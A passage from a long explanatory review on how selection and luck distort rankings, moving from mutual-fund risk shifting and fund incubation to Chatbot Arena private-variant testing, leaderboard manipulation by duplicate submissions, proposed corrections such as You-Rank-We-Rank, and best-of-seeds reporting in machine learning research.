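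Goriaev and colleagues tested how much this mattered using 811 growth funds from 1976 to 1994. The standard test gave significant support for the theory in every year from 1987 to 1991, and significant evidence against it in 1977, 1978, 1983 and 1993. They then simulated each year 10,000 times, keeping the correlations between funds but leaving out any risk shifting. Compared with these simulations, only 1991 was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one such year in 19. The result removes most of the statistical support for the original finding, but it doesn't show that managers didn't shift risk, because a test with so few independent observations could easily miss a moderate effect.

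Volatility can also change without any decision by the manager. Shares that have fallen tend to become more volatile, so a losing fund's ratio may rise even if it makes no trades. Schwarz pointed out in 2012 that unusually high or low volatility also tends to return to normal. In a rising market, many mid-year winners are funds that happened to be volatile in the first half. Their volatility then falls back, so the losers seem to have increased theirs by comparison.

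Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking at what a fund owns. Chevalier and Ellison compared funds' share holdings in September and December of the same year and found that managers changed their risk in the direction that investors' money flows rewarded. Goriaev and colleagues note that the same data pointed to the opposite conclusion when volatility was measured from monthly returns.

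The incentive may also have weakened. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that low performers took more risk towards the end of the year before 2000 but not afterwards, and that managers shifted risk less when the relation between performance and inflows became less convex. Spiegel and Zhang (2013) went further, arguing that this relation is linear when estimated correctly. If they are right, managers have no reason to take extra risk to attract inflows.

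The manager's contract may provide a different reason. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, point out that most managers receive a bonus for beating a stated benchmark, such as a share index, and pay no penalty for falling short. The bonus depends on $\max(0, P-B)$, where $P$ is the fund's return and $B$ the benchmark's. If the final gap between them follows a bell curve, an extra point of standard deviation adds about 0.40 points to the expected value of this expression when the fund is level with its benchmark, but only 0.05 points when the fund is two standard deviations ahead or behind. Managers near the benchmark therefore have the most to gain from added risk.

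Lee and colleagues found this pattern in 3,265 US share funds between 2000 and 2013. Managers close to their benchmark at mid-year increased their volatility most, while managers without performance pay did not respond this way. Funds with extremely poor returns were an exception and also took more risk, probably because their managers feared for their jobs. When the researchers assigned benchmarks at random, the effect disappeared. These results are better evidence of deliberate risk shifting than the comparison of winners and losers, because they link the behaviour to a particular term of the contract. They also suggest that a public ranking may matter less than a private bonus to the person choosing the risk.

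### When the leaders gamble

Busse found signs that winning funds increased their risk more than losing funds, and Qiu reported a similar pattern in 2003. Both took this as evidence against the idea that funds compete for rank. *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010) shows that competition for rank could produce this pattern.

In their model, many fund managers each choose a risky stock, a safe bond or a mix of the two. They cannot borrow money or bet against either asset, and both assets have the same expected return. The new money a fund attracts is a convex function of the gap between its return and the industry average, so each manager wants that gap to vary as much as possible.

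Suppose the average fund is worth 100 at mid-year and the industry has half its money in the stock. A 10% change in the stock then moves the average fund by 5. For a leader worth 110, holding only the stock changes its gap with the average by 6, and holding only the bond changes it by 5. For a trailing fund worth 90, the stock changes the gap by 4 and the bond changes it by 5. Each fund chooses the asset that changes its gap more, so the leader chooses the stock and the trailing fund chooses the bond. In general, a manager picks the stock if the fund's mid-year value is at least $2\bar\alpha$ times the industry average, where $\bar\alpha$ is the share of the industry's money in the stock.

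Taylor (2003) had reached a related result for two funds that choose between a risky and a safe investment. Each manager randomises so that the other cannot predict the choice, and the leader takes the riskier option more often. Basak and Makarov observe that a model with two strategic players poorly represents an industry with hundreds of funds. Their own model depends on limits on what managers may hold, and the effect of a lead is small unless funds differ substantially in value by mid-year. Still, it shows that a trailing fund can take a risk on its rank by investing safely when its rivals do not.

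*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) also models a leader who protects a lead, but with more rivals. Every fund starts the year at maximum risk because an early lead is valuable. Later, trailing funds stay at the maximum, and the leader cuts risk only if its lead is large enough.

| Rivals | Lead | Leader wins at spread 0 | Leader wins at spread 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
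| 1 | 1 | 84% | 76% |
| 9 | 1 | 21% | 34% |
| 9 | 2 | 81% | 67% |

Any lead is worth protecting against a single rival, but with nine rivals, as in the earlier calculation, a one-point lead is too small to protect.

Chen and colleagues tested this with daily returns from 1999 to 2022. They treated the top fifth of funds in each investment style as leaders, because inflows were much larger above that point. In the second half of the year, these leaders cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle. The cut was larger for funds with bigger leads and when leads were measured later in the year, and both results agree with the model.

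The trailing group also reduced its volatility, by 0.34 points, although under the model it should have stayed at maximum risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers with poor results fear dismissal. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1998) found that younger managers, whose jobs may depend more on avoiding bad results, take less risk specific to their funds and stay closer to typical behaviour. A reward for ranking first can therefore have little effect on people who face a heavy penalty for poor results.

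### Published top-ten lists

The nearest equivalent to a leaderboard in this industry is a list in the *Wall Street Journal*. Every quarter from 1994, the newspaper prominently published the ten funds with the highest returns over the previous twelve months in each of several categories. In *WSJ Category Kings*, Kaniel and Parham (2017) compared funds ranked tenth, the last place on the list, with funds ranked eleventh.

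Funds just above and just below the list's cutoff had very similar returns. A fund in tenth place on the morning of the last day had more than a one in four chance of dropping off the list that day, so luck largely decided which of these funds appeared. Yet the tenth-placed funds attracted 31% more new money in the following quarter, an increase of 2.2 percentage points. The less prominent lists on the newspaper's back pages produced no such jump. Since anyone could have calculated the rankings beforehand from public returns, investors were responding to the publicity rather than to new information.

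Kaniel and Parham describe the incentive this creates in *Media attention and investment decisions*, a summary of their work. A fund that is eleventh a month before the deadline gains 2.5 points of inflow on average if it rises to tenth, and loses 0.8 points if it falls to twentieth. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the fund gains 0.85 points on average. Funds near tenth place responded as this predicts. In the last month, their returns differed more from those of their category, while funds further up or down the ranking showed no such change. Near the cutoff, only funds that were unlikely to make the next quarter's list took the extra risk. The funds that made the list then spent more on advertising, especially those in sixth to tenth place.

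The comparison has two problems. Reuter (2014), in *Discussion of "WSJ Category Kings"*, noted that the newspaper and the researchers used different databases, so the researchers may sometimes have misidentified the eleventh-ranked fund. The newspaper also ran monthly lists, which could soon publicize a fund that had missed the quarterly list. Either problem is more likely to blur a jump at tenth place than to create one, and Reuter found the analysis largely convincing. Because the incentive changes sharply at one rank, the study also avoids much of the doubt about volatility in the work on losers and winners.

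### What happens to funds that shift risk

Changing a portfolio's risk could be good for investors if the manager has spotted an opportunity. Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009), in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, checked this by following funds' returns after the funds changed their risk. Their data covered 2,335 US share funds from 1980 to 2006.

For each fund, the measure is the volatility its current holdings would have had over the previous 36 months, minus the volatility of its actual returns over the same months. A positive figure means that the manager has moved into a riskier portfolio. Because both volatilities cover the same period, a change in the market cannot create the difference. The measure does not show why the manager changed the fund's risk, so it includes changes made for good reasons.

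In Huang and colleagues' sample, the funds that increased their risk most went on to earn 2.6% a year less than expected, while funds with stable risk earned 0.7% less. The expected return accounts for exposure to the market and to small companies, cheap shares and shares that have recently risen. About 13% of funds were in the group with the largest increases, and their volatility rose by about a quarter on average.

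Poor managers may change their portfolios more often, which would produce the same result without any contest for rank. To separate the explanations, Huang and colleagues compared funds by how much they had to gain from new money. Of the funds with above-median fees, 14.7% raised their volatility by at least 2.5 points, compared with 10.5% of cheaper funds. The higher-fee funds then earned 2.9% less than expected, compared with 1.2% less for the cheaper ones. Younger and smaller funds showed a similar pattern. This favours the incentive explanation, though high fees could also be a sign of poor management.

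The losses came mainly from concentrated bets on particular companies or industries. Funds that took more risk by holding less cash, or by buying shares that rise and fall more than the market, did only slightly worse. Concentrated bets also help most in a ranking, because they separate a fund from its rivals. In this market, extra risk seems to have cost investors money, whereas contest models often assume it costs nothing.

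### Starting several funds and opening the winners

Fund companies can also raise their published returns by choosing which funds the public sees. In a practice called incubation, a company starts several funds with a little of its own or its employees' money and runs them privately for a few years. It then opens some to the public, advertises their past returns, and closes the others.

If ten funds have no skill and their average returns over the trial period have a spread of 5 points, the earlier formula for the best of $n$ results implies that the best fund will beat the average by 7.7 points. If the company doubles the spread by giving the funds riskier portfolios, the best will beat the average by 15.4 points. Evans, the economist who did the first major study of fund incubation, explains in Darden School of Business' *Watch out for fairy tale returns* that private funds can hold riskier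 and more concentrated portfolios because the public does not see them. One company incubated about a dozen funds and promoted one whose return had reached 30%. That fund attracted more than $2 billion, but its later performance was mediocre.

Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, measured how much this misleads investors. Companies had incubated almost a quarter of the new funds in his 1996–2005 data. While they were private, the incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. They attracted more money when they opened to the public, but then stopped outperforming. Including the private years in fund databases overstated average risk-adjusted returns by 0.84 percentage points, with every fund counted equally. Filtering the data by a fund's age or the date it received a ticker symbol corrected the error, but removing small funds did not.

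The reversal is strong evidence of selection, since real skill should have lasted after the funds opened to the public. It may also have other causes. Money flowing in and out of a public fund can make it harder to run, and *Star Creation* adds that some companies subsidised their private funds and stopped once the public could invest. Neither explanation makes the advertised record a better guide to future returns.

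*Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009) examines how companies chose which incubated funds to open to the public, which required finding the ones they closed. Evans looked for funds whose early returns had been added to databases later, and for filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, that listed the company itself as a main shareholder. He found 172 funds that had opened to the public and 55 that had closed. During incubation, the opened funds earned 1.31% a month and the closed ones 0.18%, a difference of more than 13% a year.

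The difference was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for risk, but only 20 of the closed funds had long enough records for the main adjustments, so the test could have missed a real difference. Companies used total returns to choose which funds to sell to investors, but they promoted and demoted staff according to risk-adjusted returns. They evidently knew that risk-adjusted returns were a better measure of skill.

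Fund companies don't always open the incubated funds with the highest returns. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the funds companies opened had done worse than others during incubation. These tended to be in categories that were attracting a lot of money, or to have lower relative risk. A fund opened to fill a gap in a company's range may have a record no better than average.

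US rules allowed companies to advertise the private record of a registered fund without mentioning the funds they had closed. *Star Creation* recommends that the SEC require more disclosure or ban the practice. Evans prefers to teach investors to ignore past returns and buy index funds, which copy the whole market.

### A score that gambling cannot raise

Better measures of performance may also reduce the incentive to gamble. The standard Sharpe ratio divides a fund's average return above that of a safe investment by its volatility. Without any skill at choosing investments, a manager can protect a high ratio after a lucky start by taking less risk for the rest of the period, or improve a low ratio after a poor start by taking more.

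Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, worked out the conditions under which a score cannot be improved in such ways. Their measure is

$$\hat\Theta=\frac{1}{(1-\rho)\Delta t}\,\ln\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right)^{1-\rho}\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of periods, $\Delta t$ is the length of each in years, $r_t$ is the fund's return in period $t$, $r_{f,t}$ is the return on a safe investment, and $\rho$ sets the penalty for risk. With $\rho=3$, the formula averages the inverse square of each period's growth, so a loss lowers the score by more than an equal gain raises it. The logarithm and the factor in front convert this average to an annual return above the safe rate.

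Consider two funds over two years, with a safe return of zero and $\rho=3$.

| Fund | First year | Second year | Average return | Score | Equivalent steady return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10% | 6% | 8% | 0.076 | 7.9% a year |
| Volatile | 45% | −25% | 10% | −0.060 | −5.8% a year |

For the steady fund, the average of $1/1.10^2$ and $1/1.06^2$ is 0.858. Its logarithm is −0.153, and dividing by −2 gives 0.076. For the volatile fund, the average of $1/1.45^2$ and $1/0.75^2$ is 1.127, and the same steps give −0.060. The volatile fund has the higher average return and by far the best single year, but it gets the same score as a fund that loses 5.8% every year.

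The sum inside the brackets has a separate term for each period, so a manager's earlier results do not change which investment next month is best for the score. A fund that is behind has no more reason to gamble than one that is ahead, and a fair bet lowers the expected score of both. For example, if a fund with a certain return of 8% a year added an even chance of gaining or losing 20 percentage points each year, its long-run score would fall to the equivalent of about 2.6%.

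The score itself discourages the bet, but a prize for the highest score can restore the incentive to take it. Suppose eleven funds can each earn a guaranteed 8% in a one-year contest. If one adds the 20-point bet, its expected score falls, but it finishes alone in first place half the time. Without the bet, it would tie for first with the other ten. The score also cannot correct for funds that investors never see. A company that incubates ten funds can calculate the score for each and advertise the best one.

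### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

Fund companies and AI developers both sell to customers who use rankings to choose products. The jump in inflows at tenth place shows how valuable a small difference in rank can be when the list is prominent, even if the underlying results were already public. Something similar may happen when AI customers look only at the top few models. Incubation also closely resembles a developer privately testing several model variants before publishing one.

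Unlike a lucky benchmark score, however, a lucky investment earns money for the people who hold the fund at the time. Incubation is closer to the AI case, since the public buys the fund only after the luck has passed. Researchers have found little conclusive evidence that good fund performance persists, so a ranking of funds may consist largely of luck. But AI models differ in lasting ways, and a model that scores far above its rivals is probably better at the tasks in the test.

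The research on funds also depends on data that leaderboards rarely provide. Economists can estimate a fund's risk from hundreds of daily returns, yet they still disagree about whether losing managers gamble. Most leaderboard entries show one score and no measure of spread, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether a developer chose a more variable system. Goriaev and colleagues' warning also applies to leaderboards. Models that share training data or methods may succeed and fail together, so a test that treats them as independent will too often find patterns that aren't real.

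The evidence for selective reporting is stronger than the evidence for risk-taking, but it exists only because the law made fund companies keep records. Evans could study the 55 closed funds because their returns survived in regulatory filings. AI developers generally don't file records of the model variants they test and drop, so outsiders depend on what developers or leaderboard operators choose to release.

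## Chatbot Arena and the publication of the best private variant

Developers can do something like fund incubation on Arena, a website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. They test unreleased variants of a model under code names and see the scores before deciding which to release. University researchers launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and then Arena. In 2025, the site's critics and operators disagreed about how much a developer gains by picking the best variant, and whether that gain is luck or quality.

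### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking. A ranking by simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

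$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

Arena then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. The estimated gap in strength is $\ln(60/40)=0.41$ in each case, so A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. Arena converts strengths into scores like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a gap of 0.41 in strength equals about 70 points.

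Scores based on a limited number of votes are noisy. For a model that has received $n$ votes against opponents of similar quality, the standard error of its estimated strength is about $2/\sqrt{n}$. One unit of strength equals about 174 points, so the standard error of the score is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000.

That is large compared with the gaps between leading models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or 3 points per place. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three well-chosen votes in a public set of 57,477 Arena votes would change which model came first. Arena publishes confidence intervals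 next to the scores, but Hays and colleagues note that, as of March 2026, it gave every model its own rank, however small the difference.

### The private variants before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. The published records left out private variants, so the researchers looked for them with a script that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so these visits did not affect the ranking.

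The script found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, all shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models in April. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 private variants and Amazon had 7, while xAI and the start-up Reka had one each. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

A model's answer about its own origin is not fully reliable. Some of the private entries that answered as ChatGPT were routing systems that LMArena was testing. The three months coincided with Meta's launch, so other developers may have tested more variants at other times. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the leaderboard. But the operators did not deny the practice. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news article, quotes them as saying "We helped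 Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4".

One of Meta's models, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, then entered the public leaderboard in second place. It differed from the Maverick model that Meta's customers could download. In a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its policy. Meta had therefore built a model to suit the voters, as well as selecting from its results.

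### The case that private testing distorts the ranking

Singh and colleagues apply the best-of-n argument to private variants. They prove that the expected maximum of several noisy scores exceeds their average for any distribution of scores with some spread. The Bradley-Terry method treats the published score as an ordinary estimate of one model's strength and doesn't adjust for the discarded variants.

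The researchers estimated the gain by simulating a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. The expected-maximum formula implies that the variants' scores have a spread of about 65 points in the first case and about 27 in the second. The simulated gain therefore depends almost entirely on how much the researchers assume the variants differ.

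In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one. Suppose family A's variants average 1,190 and family B's average 1,200, both with a spread of 25 points in true quality. B's developer doesn't know about private testing and releases a variant that turns out to be typical, scoring about 1,200. A's developer tests ten variants and releases the best, which scores about 1,228. The ranking correctly shows that A's released model wins more votes than B's, but it is misleading about which developer has the better models, because B's developer probably has a variant it hasn't identified that would score about 1,238. Singh and colleagues argue that this is unfair when only some developers know they can test many variants.

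In March 2025 the researchers also ran an experiment on the live site, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that the copies were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The intervals extended about 20 points on either side of each score. If they are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. The gap is ordinary noise, but a developer could still have published the higher score and gained four places.

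Two slightly different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. Each variant had beaten the other on some of Cohere's internal tests, and both were candidates for release. Noise alone would produce a 38-point gap only about 3% of the time, so one variant was probably better at winning Arena votes. The evidence is a little weaker than that percentage suggests, because Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the highest and lowest they obtained.

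### The operators' reply

Arena answered that the simulated gains were unrelated to its data because the researchers had chosen the variance arbitrarily. In its own simulation, the gain was "around +11 Elo after 50 tests and 3000 votes" (Elo is the chess rating system). The formula gives a similar result. With a standard error of 6 points, the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. Arena's figure is therefore plausible, but near the top, where places are 3 points apart, even 11 points could raise a model three or four places.

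The operators also argued that the error shrinks as visitors keep voting, and that any larger gain must come from a better model: "Chatbot Arena helps providers identify their best models, and that is a good thing." In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they argued that the simulation confused true differences between variants with uncertainty in their scores, and wrote that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". They also pointed out that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped.

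On fairness, Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. It also denied that its policy was unstated, saying it had published its rules in March 2024. An early version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* describes anonymous tests of unreleased models. But Arena also promised in its reply that a future version would explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

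The operators first responded publicly that they "only publish the score for the model they release publicly". Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing because it missed the point. A developer that chooses its release by score will usually release its highest-scoring variant. He asked Arena to show how many variants each developer had tested and how the unreleased ones had scored.

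### How much of the gain is luck

The two sides were largely measuring different things, which a short calculation can separate. Suppose the true scores of a developer's variants have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and limited voting adds a standard error of $\sigma$. The best of $n$ observed scores is then expected to exceed the variants' average by $m_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, where $m_n$ is the multiplier from the best-of-n formula. On average, a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of this gain is a true advantage and the rest is luck. The table applies this to 27 variants, for which $m_n$ is about 2.

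| Votes per variant | Spread of true scores | Expected gain | True advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 13 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 55 | 46 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 52 | 48 | 3 |

Choosing the best of several nearly identical variants produces a fairly small gain, all of it due to luck. The gain is large when the variants differ a lot, and most of it is real. A gain of 50 points or more from testing 27 variants would therefore come mainly from finding a better one, as Arena's operators say. Outsiders don't know how much Meta's variants differed, because neither Meta nor Arena has published the variants' scores.

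The boost from luck also shrinks if the released model collects new votes. Suppose a variant's score was 13 points too high after 3,000 votes. If Arena pools old and new votes, the excess falls to about 6 points after another 3,000 and to about 1 point after 27,000. If Arena counts only the new votes, the excess disappears at once, though the score will still be noisy.

A variant's true advantage persists as new votes come in, but it is only an advantage in winning votes from Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues note that many of these visitors are software developers, who often pose puzzles and mathematics questions. Willison adds that voters tend to like bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. A variant may score higher because it is more useful, because it suits these tastes, or both, and more votes on the same site can't show which.

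Private testing may also help developers train their models to do well on Arena, because Arena shares conversation data with them. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared each version with a Llama model on ArenaHard, in which another AI model marks answers to 500 Arena prompts, and also tested each version on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

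| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. The operators objected that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge doesn't represent live voting. The effect in live voting may therefore be smaller, although the prompts did come from Arena's users. MMLU is also a narrow comparison, because a model can get better at answering open-ended requests without scoring higher on multiple-choice questions.

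### How private testing works now

In its reply, Arena said it planned to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep the mark until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated 30 April 2026), drops the ten-model threshold. If a developer tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has collected "enough fresh votes". The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the earlier votes still count afterwards.

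In a private test, Arena now gives each variant its own anonymous label and collects at least 1,000 votes, unless the developer withdraws the variant first. It shares the results privately with the developer and removes the variant from the site. The policy openly allows developers to test several variants, within the system's capacity. Once tests of a public model begin, however, the developer cannot stop them, and Arena will publish the score.

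Other rules address the problem Llama 4 exposed. To have a model ranked before its release, a developer must publicly promise to release it within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the versions differ. It also requires developers to keep ranked models available for at least 30 days.

These changes reduce the effect of luck and make it harder to publish a score for one model and release another, but developers still choose among their private variants. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the scores of all tested variants and to limit each developer to a few at a time, such as three. The policy requires neither, so readers still cannot tell whether a leading model was the only candidate or the best of 27.

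### Extra copies as extra chances

A developer can also gain from noise when every score is public. Hays and colleagues study developers that submit several copies of the same model and benefit from the highest-ranked one. They assume that voters behave as the Bradley-Terry formula describes and that every pair of models gets the same number of votes. Each developer wants first place on one or more leaderboards, such as the list of all models or the list of models that anyone can download.

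Every copy receives its own votes, so it has its own chance of being lucky. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. If $n$ developers each submit one equally good model, each has a $1/n$ chance of coming first. A developer that submits $k$ copies raises its chance to

$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}.$$

With ten developers, this is 10% for one copy, 18% for two and 53% for ten.

But the copy is also a new competitor. Its matchups with every other model, including the developer's original, change all the estimated strengths. This can help or hurt the developer, so it may offset part of the gain. Hays and colleagues prove that the effect of adding a competitor becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. Under those conditions, another copy benefits a developer if the model has a reasonable chance of coming first and the developer isn't already almost certain to win.

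A simulation measured the gain from publishing the best private variant. It treated the scores on Arena's largest leaderboards on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, added one to five copies of a model, and recorded the rank of the best copy after simulated voting. One extra copy raised some models seven or more places. More copies raised them further, but each added slightly less than the one before.

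The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and multi-turn conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. They were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, where each pair had more votes. Models in the middle of a tight cluster gained most, because a few points took them past many rivals. The best models gained almost nothing, partly because they had little room to rise. A copy is therefore more useful for moving a mid-ranked model up a specialised leaderboard than for taking first place overall.

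These simulations make the ranking look more reliable than it is, since real voters don't follow the formula exactly and the published scores are only estimates. They also leave out the chance that the operators would notice or refuse a duplicate. But a developer doesn't need an exact copy. Hays and colleagues mention near-identical versions saved during the same training run, which would be hard for an outsider to identify as copies.

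### Ranking one's own models in advance

Hays and colleagues propose a mechanism called You-Rank-We-Rank, which removes most of the gain without detecting copies. Each developer must rank its own models. Arena would estimate scores from the votes as usual, then cap each model's score at the lowest estimate among the models its developer ranked above it.

Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and each copy is equally likely to score 1,190 or 1,210. The developer has to declare one of them before seeing the scores, so it can't know which will score higher.

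| Score of copy declared first | Score of copy declared second | Best score now | Best score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,210 |
| 1,210 | 1,190 | 1,210 | 1,210 |
| 1,190 | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,190 |
| 1,190 | 1,190 | 1,190 | 1,190 |
| Average | | 1,205 | 1,200 |

Under the current method, the developer gets 1,210 unless both copies are unlucky. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the third row changes because taking the minimum lowers the lucky second copy's score to 1,190. The best corrected score is always that of the copy declared first, so the developer has the same chance of getting 1,210 as with one copy.

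If the copies score $X$ and $Y$ in the declared order, their corrected scores are $X$ and $\min(X,Y)$, so the higher score is always $X$. The correction does not quite cancel the effect of adding a copy, because the copy still competes against other models and so changes their scores. In the simulations, the average gain from copies fell to about zero, although a few models still rose by up to two places.

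The correction can also make the ranking more accurate, because developers know things about their models that a limited number of votes cannot show. Hays and colleagues prove that if developers declare the true order, the largest error in any score never increases. In their simulations, the corrected ranking was usually more accurate than the current one even when developers made moderate mistakes.

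Serious ranking mistakes do more harm. If a developer ranks a model with a true score of 1,180 above one with a true score of 1,210, the better model's score stays at about 1,180 however many people vote. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest a version that applies the correction only when the models' confidence intervals overlap. They also think private tests could help developers learn how their models rank, as long as the public score uses only new votes.

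A developer may also have a reason to declare a false order. Suppose it has a closed model with a true score of 1,205 and a downloadable one at 1,200. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but the downloadable model might win the list for its own category. If the developer declares the true order, an unlucky result for the closed model will also lower the downloadable model's score. With a standard error of 10 points for each model, this lowers the downloadable model's score by about 3.5 points on average. Declaring the downloadable model first avoids this loss, and the developer gives up nothing because the closed model had no chance of winning.

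This incentive fades as votes accumulate and the estimates settle into their true order. Arena could also remove it by applying the correction separately within each category, since the closed model would then have no effect on the downloadable list. But two models might then appear in opposite orders on different lists.

A harder problem is that Arena accepts new models continuously, whereas the proofs assume that everyone submits at once. A developer could enter one copy, see its score, and add another above it in the declared order. The old copy's bad luck would not limit the new one, so the developer could keep adding copies until one scored well. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

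### When added models help a different one

In Hays and colleagues' study, copies of a model help because any of them may get a lucky score. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues show that adding copies of one model can also raise the rank of another. They call this strategic nomination, a term from the study of elections. When every pair of models is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry method ranks models by total wins. A model's rank therefore depends on which opponents are included, and new entries can hurt some models more than others.

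Fleisig and colleagues tested this on a public Arena dataset with 55 models and just over 100,000 votes. Adding ten copies of another model typically raised the target model by one to seven places. The largest rise was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. As in Hays and colleagues' simulations, models just below a tight cluster were the easiest to move. Ordinary releases can have a similar but smaller effect. Including or excluding one family of models moved others by up to four places, though random variation accounted for part of this.

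The larger figures probably overstate what would happen on the live site. The researchers gave each copy the original's voting record, so any luck in that record counted again with every copy. A real copy would collect new votes. Arena's main text leaderboard also has more than 5 million votes, and Fleisig and colleagues found that the manipulation needed grows roughly in proportion to the data. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the dataset they used. They did not try the method on the live rankings.

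You-Rank-We-Rank probably would not prevent this, because it corrects a developer's scores only against its other models' scores. Hays and colleagues showed that a new competitor has little effect if voters follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In real votes, a model may do better against a particular rival than their overall scores predict, and adding copies of that rival gives the difference more weight.

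Fleisig and colleagues tried a defence that gives more weight to wins by models with strong overall records. It cut the largest possible rise from 15 places to 8 but slightly increased the average rise, from 2.74 places to 2.81. They also suggest the simpler measure of stopping developers from submitting many similar models at once.

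## Random seeds and the reporting of the luckiest training run

A developer may privately test variants on Arena that differ in design or training data. A researcher can get a similar choice of scores from a single method by training it several times with different random seeds, then reporting only the highest score. This form of best-of-n is called max-over-seeds. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 2 points, the best run will score about 3 points above the average, so an equally good rival method trained only once will usually look worse.

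### Early evidence from reinforcement learning

Much of the early evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated two-legged animal run, keeping the settings the same and changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' averages differed significantly ($t=-9.09$, $p=0.0016$).

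There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some exaggerate the difference between the groups. If all ten results come from the same bell curve, comparing the five highest with the five lowest typically gives a p-value of about 0.003. A single split is therefore weak evidence of how often five-run averages mislead, but it shows how convincing a false difference can look, especially if someone chooses which runs go in each group.

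Henderson and colleagues named papers in which researchers had chosen to report only the top few of several training runs. Averaging the best five of ten runs raises a method's apparent performance by 0.74 standard deviations. This is equivalent to a scoring rule that drops the worst half of the results.

Five runs can also mislead when nobody selects them. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two algorithms that perform equally well on the same running task. With five seeds each, they found a significant difference ($p=0.031$), with a 95% confidence interval of 259 to 1,564 points of reward.

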